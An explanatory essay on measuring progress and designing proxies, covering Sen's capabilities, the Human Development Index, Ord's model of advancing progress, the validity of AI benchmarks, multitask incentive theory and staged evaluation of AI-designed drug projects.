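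Sen gives the example of two people with the same income, one of whom has a disability and uses a wheelchair. She can go only where the wheelchair can, and paying for it leaves her less to spend on everything else. Asking how satisfied she is would not reliably reveal these disadvantages, because she may have learned to expect little.

When planners count the benefits of a technology, opportunities matter as well as results. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may eat equally little, but only the first could have eaten. Similarly, an AI tutor on a phone gives a girl the capability to learn algebra only if she has a phone, can charge it, understands the language and gets an hour free from chores. A company that counts downloads won't learn whether these conditions are met.

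However, opportunities are hard to observe. Researchers can use a survey to find out whether someone voted, but finding out whether they could have voted takes more work. Sen also declined to fix a list of the capabilities that matter, though the philosopher Martha Nussbaum has proposed one. In practice, researchers mostly measure functionings, such as literacy and length of life, and treat them as evidence of capabilities.

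### The Human Development Index

The best-known measure to come out of this work is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations has published since 1990. Sen's friend Mahbub ul Haq, a Pakistani economist, wanted a single figure that was "as vulgar as GDP" but about human life, according to Harvard Magazine's *Amartya Sen proposes a measure of poverty that looks beyond income*. Sen thought one number was too coarse but helped design the index.

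The index combines health, education and income, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

The health score is (life expectancy − 20) ÷ 65. The income score is ln(income per person ÷ 100) ÷ ln(750), so each extra dollar counts for less as a country gets richer.

The formula gives the three parts equal weight, but the trade-off this implies between income and life expectancy differs greatly between rich and poor countries. Take two countries where life expectancy is 72. If income is about $2,700 a person, one more year of life expectancy raises the index as much as an extra $180 of income. If income is about $38,700, one more year counts as much as an extra $4,700. The economist Martin Ravallion criticised the index for putting such a low money value on life in poor countries. Its defenders can reply that $180 matters far more to a poor family than to a rich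 one. But few people who read the rankings know that the formula contains a judgement about how much income a year of life is worth.

In *A Decade of Human Development*, Sen (2000) wrote that it would be "a great mistake" to concentrate too much on the HDI, although he was one of its main creators. He thought the weights should be chosen through public argument, which no technical method could replace. Governments made the mistake he warned against when they worked to climb the HDI ranking but ignored the report it appeared in.

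### The 2026 dashboard

The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP published a set of 31 indicators in May 2026. They cover:

- peace, human rights and respect for the planet, such as deaths in conflict and greenhouse gas emissions
- current well-being, such as healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness and time spent on unpaid care
- equity, such as poverty and the share of wealth that the richest 1% own
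- sustainability, such as natural resources, trust and the stock of buildings and machines

The group treats technology and research as "enablers" of well-being, so it left them out of the dashboard, which was meant to measure only outcomes. A country with better AI therefore scores no higher unless one of those outcomes improves. This is the right way to treat something people want mainly for what it brings. But the group did not follow the rule everywhere. The dashboard includes the share of rural people who live within two kilometres of an all-season road, even though a road is useful only for reaching other places.

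A dashboard cannot show whether a country is better off overall when some indicators rise and others fall. The group considered two headline numbers to go with it. The first was household income adjusted for inequality. The second would also be reduced when health, the environment or some other part of life fell below a benchmark. The members could not agree on either, and governments have not agreed since. By September, some governments wanted no headline number, some wanted a few, and some wanted a single index (United Nations, 2026). Talks resumed in November and are meant to lead to a General Assembly resolution.

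In the meantime, planners can keep the indicators separate and try several sets of weights that reasonable people might choose. If one programme ranks first under every set, the disagreement about weights does not affect the choice. If the top programme changes, planners should report which weights change it.

### Progress away from problems

People who disagree about ends can still agree on many improvements. In *Moral Progress* (2021), the philosopher Philip Kitcher explains why by distinguishing progress towards a goal from progress away from a problem. A traveller makes the first kind by getting closer to a destination. A doctor who finds a way to relieve migraines makes the second kind, and does not need an idea of perfect health to do so. Kitcher thinks that much human progress is of the second kind.

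A hedonist, a follower of Sen and a religious believer would give different accounts of the good life, but all three would count the decline of Guinea worm disease as progress. The worm grows up to a metre long inside a person and comes out slowly through a painful blister. Cases fell from about 3.5 million a year in the mid-1980s to 15 in 2024, and much of the work relied on cloth water filters and health education.

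People still have to agree on what counts as a problem. Some researchers think ageing is one, while Daniel Callahan thought medicine should stop trying to push back death in old age. Kitcher counts a problem as genuine if the people it affects, or their representatives, would recognise it in a discussion where everyone was well informed and took the others' interests seriously. No actual discussion is like that, but a planner can at least ask the people affected.

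Kitcher's approach has two other limits. Solving one problem can create another, as Dewey observed, and the distinction does not help us judge which problem is worse. It also fits some inventions badly. Few people in 1870 felt the lack of recorded music was a problem, but most people today would be sorry to lose their recordings. A planner could therefore begin with problems that nearly everyone recognises, and treat more ambitious goals as proposals that need a separate defence.

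### Moving everything forward by a year

Supporters of faster progress often argue that life tends to get better, so reaching every stage sooner would make each later year better than it would have been. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay on the website of the research group Forethought, that this argument depends on whether faster progress also brings humanity's eventual end closer.

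Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, writes the value of the whole future as

V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt

Here v(t) is the value of human life per year at time t, τ is the time when humanity ends, and V is the area under the curve. If science, wealth, institutions and morals all advance by a year together, humanity skips a year at today's level. Whether humanity also ends a year earlier depends on what causes its end.

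- If the date of the end is fixed, for example by an asteroid, humanity gets an extra year at the final level. The change in V is about v(τ) − v(0).
- If the end comes a year sooner as well, for example because it follows from some dangerous invention, there is no extra year. The change is about −v(0).

Suppose the future lasts 1,000 years and its value rises steadily from 1 per year, the value of the present year, to 10 per year, for a total of 5,500. If the end date is fixed, bringing everything forward by a year skips a year worth 1 and adds a year worth 10, for a net gain of 9. If the end also comes a year sooner, no year is added and the loss is 1. Ord compares this loss to skipping a good early song on an album that gets better, because the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

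The gain would still be 9 if the future lasted a million years and ended at the same level. The value of preventing extinction depends much more on how long the future lasts. Cutting the risk of imminent extinction by one in 1,000 would be worth 5.5 in the shorter future and 5,500 in the longer one.

AI might also make progress permanently faster, which is a different change.

| Change | End date fixed | End comes sooner too |
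|---|---|---|
| Everything moves forward by one year | +9 | −1 |
| Everything happens 1% faster from now on | +45 | −54 |

If people do not know which kind of end to expect, the one-year advance is worth having as long as the chance of a fixed end is above 10%, because the possible gain is much larger than the loss. The permanent speed-up is much harder to justify, since that chance must be above about 55%, because it gives people less time at every stage, including the best ones.

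### Objections to Ord's model

One objection is that faster progress might shorten a dangerous period. Suppose the world runs a 0.1% risk of extinction each year at its present stage, perhaps from nuclear weapons, and moving forward by a year avoids one year of that risk. In the example, this saves about 5.5, which is more than the 1 it loses. Ord accepts that an advance could be good for this reason. But the objection applies only to dangers that last as long as a stage does. If the danger comes from a single invention, humanity faces all of it however quickly it reaches that invention.

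Progress could also protect people against natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. Ord replies that the natural risk of extinction is small, while progress seems to have added larger risks. Others argue that a society that stops advancing will decline. This may be true, but Ord compares reaching the same stages earlier with reaching them later, and he agrees that progress may be better than standing still.

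The result also depends on the present year having positive value. Someone who thinks the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs everything good about human life today should be glad to skip the present year, even if the end also comes sooner. And the calculation assumes that value adds up over time and that a good year counts equally whenever it happens, which not everybody accepts.

The most practical objection is that nobody can move everything forward at once. Ord estimates that advancing everything by one year might take roughly a year's work by everyone alive. Real programmes advance only some fields. Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in a decade is mainly about biology, and the same knowledge could help people make vaccines or dangerous viruses. A planner can usefully ask which will come first, because a programme that produces the vaccines first can be good even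 if speeding up everything would be bad.

### What measures of AI progress stand for

AI companies and researchers reported large gains on several measures of AI progress in late 2026. In September, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025 was about 5%. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 did at least as well as a human professional on 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, up from 2.5% for the best agent in October 2025. Anthropic also said in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics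 as resolved in six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

| Measure | What it records | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4: 97.6% | Correct answers to hard set problems | Choosing good questions; explaining the answers |
| Remote Labor Index: 41.3% | Projects that judges rate as good as a professional's | Whether anyone is better off; long work with colleagues |
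| Anthropic's code: over 90% | Who wrote the code | Whether the code was needed; who decided what to build |
| Open problems: 32 of 100 | Well-known questions with an answer | Whether people understand more |

These are very large gains in what AI can do, and they are clearly not due to luck, but nobody will live longer or work less until people put the new abilities to use.

The 90% figure for code is the easiest to misread. A count of code has the same weakness as the nail factory's tonnage, because a company can write more code than it needs. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. That is a large share, up from under 1% in February, but someone who saw only the 90% figure might think that people had almost nothing left to do.

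Another problem with FrontierMath is that a model scoring 97.6% on Tier 4 has almost no room to improve, so the tier can no longer show whether the next model is better.

### Thurston and the count of solved problems

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the American mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians' real task was to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proofs were one way of doing it. He thought that his colleagues should not judge progress by the number of theorems they proved.

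He had learned this from experience. As a young man he proved major results about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a few years most other mathematicians had left the subject, and some told him he was killing it. Thurston came to think that his papers had given people theorems to admire but not the way of thinking that had led him to them. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining his ideas and proved fewer theorems himself. Many others joined in, and he thought the subject was better for it.

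Thurston made a similar point about the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked a huge number of cases. Thurston thought the controversy over their proof came from mathematicians' wish to understand why the theorem was true, as well as to know that it was, and had little to do with doubts about its truth.

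When people had to solve every problem, the number of solved problems was a fair proxy for understanding. A famous problem usually stayed open because existing ideas were not enough, so solving it took new ones, which other people then used. An AI system that can try many more combinations of known methods than people can might solve a problem without any new idea, or produce a long proof containing a new idea that no person has yet identified. The number of solved problems could then rise much faster than understanding. AI developers also have a reason to choose famous problems, because solving them makes news.

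The opposite view is that a proof has value whether a person or a machine finds it. If a theorem guarantees that an algorithm is fast, engineers can use the algorithm whether or not anyone finds the proof enlightening. A negative result can save people years of work on something false. People can also come to understand a machine's proof later by studying it, shortening it and asking the machine to explain it. Human proofs are not always enlightening either. The original proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, ran to thousands of pages across hundreds of papers, and very few people have understood all of it.

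Both views are partly right, because a count of proofs measures how many questions have answers, which is worth knowing, but is only indirect evidence of understanding. Mathematicians can look for understanding directly by checking whether later papers use an idea from an AI proof on other problems, whether someone has found a version short enough to teach, and whether people who have studied the proof can solve related problems they could not solve before. These signs take a few years to appear, so it is too early to say how much understanding the 32 results have brought.

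### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to

A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Many benchmarks are presented without a strong argument that they do. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only about 16% came with statistical tests for comparing models, and about half were meant to measure something, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that has no clear and agreed definition. Small differences between models on such tests may mean little. A rise from 5% to 97.6% is large enough to show improvement on the kind of problem tested, and the only doubt is how far the skill extends to other kinds.

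A system that does well in tests can also do badly in actual use. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It is much older and simpler than today's models, but a hospital buying a newer system should still test it on its own patients before relying on the developer's score.

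In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. A plausible reason is that developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers when a program can check them. Benchmark designers prefer the same kind of task because it is easy to score. AI should therefore improve fastest in mathematics and code, where people can also measure its progress best, so scores will tend to overstate progress in general.

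Their main evidence is a test in which AI agents attempted open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. But the agents worked on only two research questions, and newer models have come out since. The Remote Labor Index is also partial counterevidence, because people have to judge the finished projects, and its best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. AI is clearly improving at work that no program can mark. It is harder to say whether the gap between its performance on that work and on checkable tasks is widening, since nobody has a common scale for the two.

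Kapoor and colleagues also expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI does, and think this will determine how quickly AI's benefits arrive. In medicine, AI may find promising drugs much faster while trials still take years. They want researchers to ask how to make trials quicker without making them less safe, and do not dismiss AI because of the delay. For a health ministry, the time between finding a promising drug and patients getting better would be a more useful measure of AI progress than any of the four in the table.

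## Writing and reviewing a plan for AI-driven progress

A plan that keeps its final goals in view can fit on two pages. The table has seven entries, filled in for a hypothetical fund that wants to use AI to find treatments for heart failure.

| Entry | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| End | What people want for its own sake, and who will have it | People with heart failure, including those over 80, live longer and can do more each day |
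| Causal chain | Each step from the work to the end | AI picks a target → a molecule acts on it → the heart pumps better → patients live longer and do more |
| Measures | One for each link | Laboratory test of the target; effect of the molecule on it; blood pumped per beat; survival and daily activity |
| Evidence | Why each measure should predict the next | In past trials, did drugs that improved pumping more also save more lives? |
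| Direct check | A test of the end that affects nobody's pay | Outside statisticians follow a random sample of patients for five years |
| Limit | How hard to pursue the measure | Choose at random among the best-scoring tenth of molecules |
| Revision | A date, and events that would bring it forward | March 2030, or as soon as pumping improves and survival does not |

### Filling in the entries

A broad end, such as better health, lets staff follow up unexpected discoveries, but a narrow one, such as fewer deaths within five years, is easier to check and harder to reinterpret afterwards. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, lists unclear or conflicting goals among four main causes of failure. The fund could write down the broad end and two or three results that would count as failing it. It should also specify which patients it aims to help. If it leaves out people over 80,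 its staff can raise average survival by testing drugs only on younger and healthier people.

A longer causal chain shows more places where the plan could fail, but every link needs a measure and somebody to collect it. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so gives marks for asking them. Students then ask questions that help nobody. If the teacher had drawn the causal chain, they might have seen that interest in the subject probably produces both the questions and the learning.

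Several measures are harder to game than one, though also harder to understand. Manheim points out that a school that counts only reading and arithmetic gives science and art a weight of zero, so even a crude measure of them helps. But adding tests does not help if pupils can cheat on all of them. Planners can also keep a measure secret, or choose it after the work is done, which makes gaming harder but can seem unfair. As a compromise, they can publish the measures in advance and draw the weights at random afterwards. This works better for comparing teams than for setting pay.

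Before adopting a measure, planners can hold a pre-mortem, in which they assume that the measure rose but the goal it stands for was no closer, and try to explain why. In an AI programme, they can also train a small model to maximise the proposed score and see how it does so.

When a mistake would hurt patients, it is better for the fund to wait for evidence that each measure predicts the next. If the first steps are cheap and easy to reverse, it is better to start work and label the weak links as untested.

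The direct check takes money from other projects, and staff who trust their measure may see it as a waste, but without it nobody would find out if the measure stopped tracking the end. Following a random sample keeps the cost down. If the results affected bonuses, staff would have a reason to influence them, but a check with no consequences is easy to ignore. The plan should name the person who must respond to the results and say what that person can change.

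Limiting how much of a measure is rewarded reduces gaming. Manheim suggests rewarding a good enough level instead of every increase, and gives the example of sales staff who become less aggressive when their bonus depends on reaching a fixed target. But people may stop trying once they reach the target. A maximum can also become a target. When regulators capped the hours that airline crews could work, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible, and crews may have ended up more tired than before. For AI systems that select among many options, the fund can raise the selection pressure in stages and stop when results on the direct check stop improving.

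Manheim's six-step design process ends with setting a review date and listing events that should trigger an earlier review. Frequent revision lets people use what they learn, which matters when AI can change a field within a year, but it also gives a struggling team more chances to lower its standards. The fund could let staff propose new measures every year and leave changes to the goal itself to a separate group that includes patients and meets less often.

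### Paying people for measured work

Bonuses can do harm even when the measure is accurate. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend less time on things the tests leave out, such as curiosity and clear writing.

Suppose a chemist will happily work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and divide those hours as her manager asks. She designs molecules, which the manager can count, and checks whether their targets matter in the disease, work the manager cannot observe. A molecule aimed at the wrong target is worthless, so the value of her week is the hours she spends designing multiplied by the hours she spends checking.

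| Pay | Hours designing | Hours checking | Value of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Bonus for each molecule | 50 | 0 | 0 |

She works ten more hours because of the bonus, but she spends them all on the task it rewards, and her week's work is worth nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus is zero when an unmeasured task is essential and the worker finds both tasks equally tiring.

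The answer changes if the measured work has enough value by itself. Suppose other laboratories can use the molecules, so each hour of designing adds 20. With a fixed salary, the manager's best option is 30 hours of designing and 10 of checking, worth 30 × 10 + 30 × 20 = 900. With the bonus, the chemist spends 50 hours designing, worth 50 × 20 = 1,000, so the bonus is worth paying if it costs less than 100.

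Often the two tasks compete only partly. If the manager can measure designing accurately, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus amounts to

bonus per hour of designing = value of that hour − (hours of checking it displaces × value of an hour of checking)

If an extra hour of designing is worth 50 and displaces 0.6 hours of checking worth 60 an hour, the bonus should be 50 − (0.6 × 60) = 14. The bonus should be even lower if the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, because her pay then depends partly on luck. If designing made checking easier, the bonus should be more than 50.

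Managers can also divide the tasks between workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom find it best to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. In an AI programme, one team could earn bonuses for the molecules its agents design while a salaried team checks the targets. This doesn't work when one person has to supply both qualities, such as speed and care.

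Fast-food chains fit the theory. Franchisees own their restaurants' future profits and keep at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. A strong bonus might lead those managers to neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure. The pattern may have other causes too, such as differences in who applies for each job.

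### Choosing a director who leans the other way

The chemist stops checking partly because she has no preference between the two tasks. In *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) ask whether an organisation should look for a manager who does have a preference. In their model, a manager divides resources between two goals and knows better than the organisation which will yield more. Bonuses lead the manager to use that knowledge. The best bonuses are stronger for the better-measured goal, so they also draw too many resources towards it. The organisation can correct this by appointing someone who cares more than it does about the worse-measured goal.

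If outputs and measures all vary by the same amount, the best bias is

bias = (ρ₂ − ρ₁) ÷ (3c + k)

Here ρ₂ and ρ₁ are the correlations between measure and true output for the better- and worse-measured goals. The constants c and k set how much the manager and the organisation lose by departing from the split each prefers.

Suppose a fund wants to divide its money equally between producing drug candidates, which it measures well (ρ₂ = 0.9), and understanding the disease, which it measures badly (ρ₁ = 0.3). With c = k = 1, the best bias is 0.6 ÷ 4 = 0.15, so the fund should look for a director who would choose to spend 65% of the money on understanding the disease.

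| | Unbiased director | Biased director |
|---|---|---|
| Share the director would choose to spend on understanding | 50% | 65% |
| Bonus rate for drug candidates | 0.35 | 0.375 |
| Bonus rate for understanding | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Average share spent on understanding | 40% | 50% |
| Value after costs (no bonuses = 100) | 119.5 | 120.3 |

On average, the biased director spends exactly what the fund wanted, even with a stronger bonus for drug candidates, but the gain in value is under 1%. If the fund instead kept the unbiased director and doubled the correlation for its measure of understanding to 0.6, the value would rise to 128.5. These figures depend on the constants, but a fund that can improve its worse measure should probably do that first.

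Chaigneau and colleagues' model is theoretical, and they have no data on how such managers perform. An unbiased manager is best in some cases, for example when the organisation measures both goals equally well or when the manager has no extra information about what will succeed. Too strong a bias also does harm. The manager's preferences are fixed in the model, but in one experiment on surrogation, people kept favouring a measure after the bonus for it had ended. A director who starts out devoted to understanding the disease might be less devoted to it after five years of bonuses for drug candidates.

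The model suggests hospitals should hire doctors who care about prevention and still pay them for procedures. Chaigneau and colleagues would reduce that bonus only if the hospital cannot find such doctors or build a culture that puts patients first. Interviewers may struggle to tell which candidates care about prevention, since all of them have a reason to say they do. If the fund can't tell, a salary with little or no bonus is safer.

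### Ends that people go on disputing

Planning meetings won't resolve every disagreement about ends. One way to handle those that remain is what Nguyen calls value federalism, which means setting some values for everyone and leaving others to small groups or individuals. For example, he sees little reason for everyone to share one specification of good music or family life.

A national AI health programme could use the same division. It could require every region to count deaths and serious side effects the same way. Regions could decide whether to spend additional funding on home care or shorter waits, and patients could choose between a treatment that adds months of life and one that makes them more comfortable.

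The case for local choice is that local people know things a ministry doesn't. A World Bank handbook recommends giving field staff broad discretion, along with monitoring that regularly compares theory with practice. The case against is that services become unequal and harder to compare, and a local majority can neglect a minority just as a national one can. A common minimum for every region would limit these harms.

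Even people who help set a shared target can let it crowd out everything else they care about, which Nguyen calls value swamping. The programme could protect other ends by reserving part of its budget, say a tenth, for work that would not count towards any of the national measures.

Federalism helps less when people disagree about a decision they have to make together. Suppose six of a fund's ten board members care only about longer life and four only about comfort. They agree to score projects with weights of 60% for longer life and 40% for comfort. A project that scores 10 for longer life and 0 for comfort gets 6 points, and one with the reverse scores gets 4. If all the projects are like these, every dollar goes to longer life and the four members get nothing from the compromise. Dividing the budget 60 to 40 would fund both kinds of project.

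Splitting the money also has drawbacks. Some projects need a large sum to work, and members may exaggerate their views to win a larger share. The board could instead set a minimum for each end and choose freely among the plans that meet both minimums. Manheim recommends structured discussion first, because people who explore a conflict often find a goal they can all accept. He also warns that a compromise that leaves the conflict unaddressed can produce a measure that serves no coherent goal. If the dispute remains, the plan should record it so reviewers do not mistake the weights for an agreed account of what matters.

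### Twenty early projects or twelve later ones

Suppose a fund has $60 million for AI-designed treatments. It can back 20 projects and judge them early by a proxy, or back 12 and wait to see whether patients do better. All the numbers here are invented:

- A project costs $3 million to take to a proxy result, which arrives after two years, or $5 million to take to an outcome, which arrives after six.
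- A quarter of the projects produce a treatment that works, and half of all projects pass the proxy.
- The fund counts benefits over 12 years. A treatment that works is worth 4 points for each year in use, and one that does not costs 2 points a year in side effects and wasted money.

If the fund waits for outcomes, 3 of its 12 projects succeed and patients use the resulting treatments for six years, which is worth 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 points.

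If it relies on the proxy, 10 of the 20 treatments go into use for ten years. Call the share of them that work q. The value is

10 × (10q × 4 − 10(1 − q) × 2) = 600q − 200

This is more than 72 when q is above 272 ÷ 600, so the choice flips when more than about 45% of the treatments that pass the proxy really work. Only 5 of the 20 projects work and 10 pass, so a proxy no better than a coin toss would give 25% and a perfect one 50%. To reach 45%, the proxy has to pass about 91% of the treatments that work and only 36% of those that do not.

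The fund could also work in stages, on the model of accelerated approval. It takes 14 projects to a proxy result for $42 million and releases the seven that pass. It then spends $14 million following those seven to an outcome and withdraws the failures after year six. The remaining $4 million pays outside analysts. Treatments that work are in use for ten years and the others for only four, so the value is

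7q × 4 × 10 − 7(1 − q) × 2 × 4 = 336q − 56

| Share of passing treatments that work | 20 projects, proxy only | 12 projects, outcome only | 14 projects, staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −50 | 72 | 28 |
| 40% | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| 50% | 100 | 72 | 112 |

The staged plan is better than waiting once q is above about 38%, instead of 45%, and it is always better than relying on the proxy alone. Below 38%, waiting is still best. Among cancer approvals based on surrogates, researchers have shown a survival gain in about a quarter of those they later tested. The true share that help may be higher, but a fund that expected a rate near a quarter should wait.

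These results depend heavily on how much harm failures do. If a useless treatment did no harm, the proxy-only plan would beat waiting whenever q was above 18%, a level that even a coin toss would reach. The staged plan also depends on getting outcome results on time. If they came four years late, its value at a q of 40% would fall from 78 to 45, and the fund would have done better to wait from the start.

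It may be cheaper to improve the proxy than to add projects. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, describe drug development as a series of tests, each of which multiplies the odds that a candidate is good:

odds after a test = odds before × (share of good candidates that pass ÷ share of bad ones that pass)

The fund's starting odds are 1 to 3. A proxy that passes 80% of good treatments and 40% of bad ones doubles them to 2 to 3, so q is 40%. In Scannell and Bosley's simulations, raising the correlation between a test and the real outcome by 0.1 could help as much as screening ten or even a hundred times as many candidates. That result applies when good candidates are very rare. When one project in four is good, as in the fund's case, the number of candidates screened matters more.

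Proxies that are easy to compute can still be very useful early on. In the drug programmes simulated in *DrugGym*, those with a budget of 200 molecules succeeded 7% of the time without a scoring model, and 73% of the time when a model scored 20 molecules for each one made and tested. The programmes tested the chosen molecules soon after scoring them, so they did not have to wait years to correct errors in the scores.

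### How plans fail

Direct checks are easy to cut because their cost is visible immediately, while the harm from losing them is not. The National Assessment of Educational Progress tests samples of American pupils and gives no individual school a score, so schools have little reason to teach to it. It costs about $190 million a year, according to APM Reports (2025). In April 2025 its board cancelled more than a dozen planned tests, citing "the imperative for cost efficiencies" (National Assessment Governing Board, 2025). A board member told Education Week (2025) that the cuts were partly a response to "clear signals from the administration of the need to reduce spending". The administration had already cancelled a test that tracked the reading and mathematics of 17-year-olds for more than 50 years.

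In May 2026 the board voted 16 to 3 for an expanded schedule (Chalkbeat, 2026) that restores some of the cancelled tests (K-12 Dive). But the 17-year-olds of 2025 can no longer be tested at that age. A fund can protect its check by putting the money for it in a separate account at the start. This leaves less to spend in an emergency, which is a reason to keep the check small.

Planned reviews also run late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, by the inspector general of the US health department, examined 278 approvals. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that 104 of them still had incomplete follow-up trials, and 35 of those had missed at least one planned completion date, four by more than five years. Public insurance programmes spent over $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on drugs with overdue trials, according to CenterWatch's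 *New Trial Designs Needed to Make Accelerated Approval Work, FDA Leaders Say*. A separate study, also covered by RAPS, found that 54% of 177 required trials missed their due date.

Some of these trials were hard to run, and many of the late ones did finish. Others have left patients waiting years to learn whether a drug works. The FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, in 2016. Eight years later, its confirmatory trial had still not produced evidence that the drug works, as BioSpace's *Inspector General Questions FDA’s Accelerated Approval for Biogen, Sarepta Drugs* reports. A review date is harder to ignore if funding or approval ends then unless somebody renews it. Patients could lose a good drug because of a delay unrelated to the drug, so the plan should allow one short extension, with published reasons.

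People can also rewrite the goal to fit the results. The closest well-documented case is the law schools that, in Nguyen's account, gave up their missions to suit a ranking, although they were not trying to disguise a failure. The purpose of a measure can change similarly. The Year 1 Phonics Check in British schools began as a way to find children at risk of struggling with reading, but Manheim describes how it quickly became a way to grade teachers and schools.

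A fund can make such changes visible by keeping every earlier version of its stated end, along with the date of each change, the reason for it and who made it. Reviewers can then judge finished work by the version that applied when the work began. Some changes will be right, for example when patients say they would rather be able to climb the stairs than live a few weeks longer. A reviewer should look harder at a new end that appears soon after a disappointing result and closely matches what the programme had already achieved.
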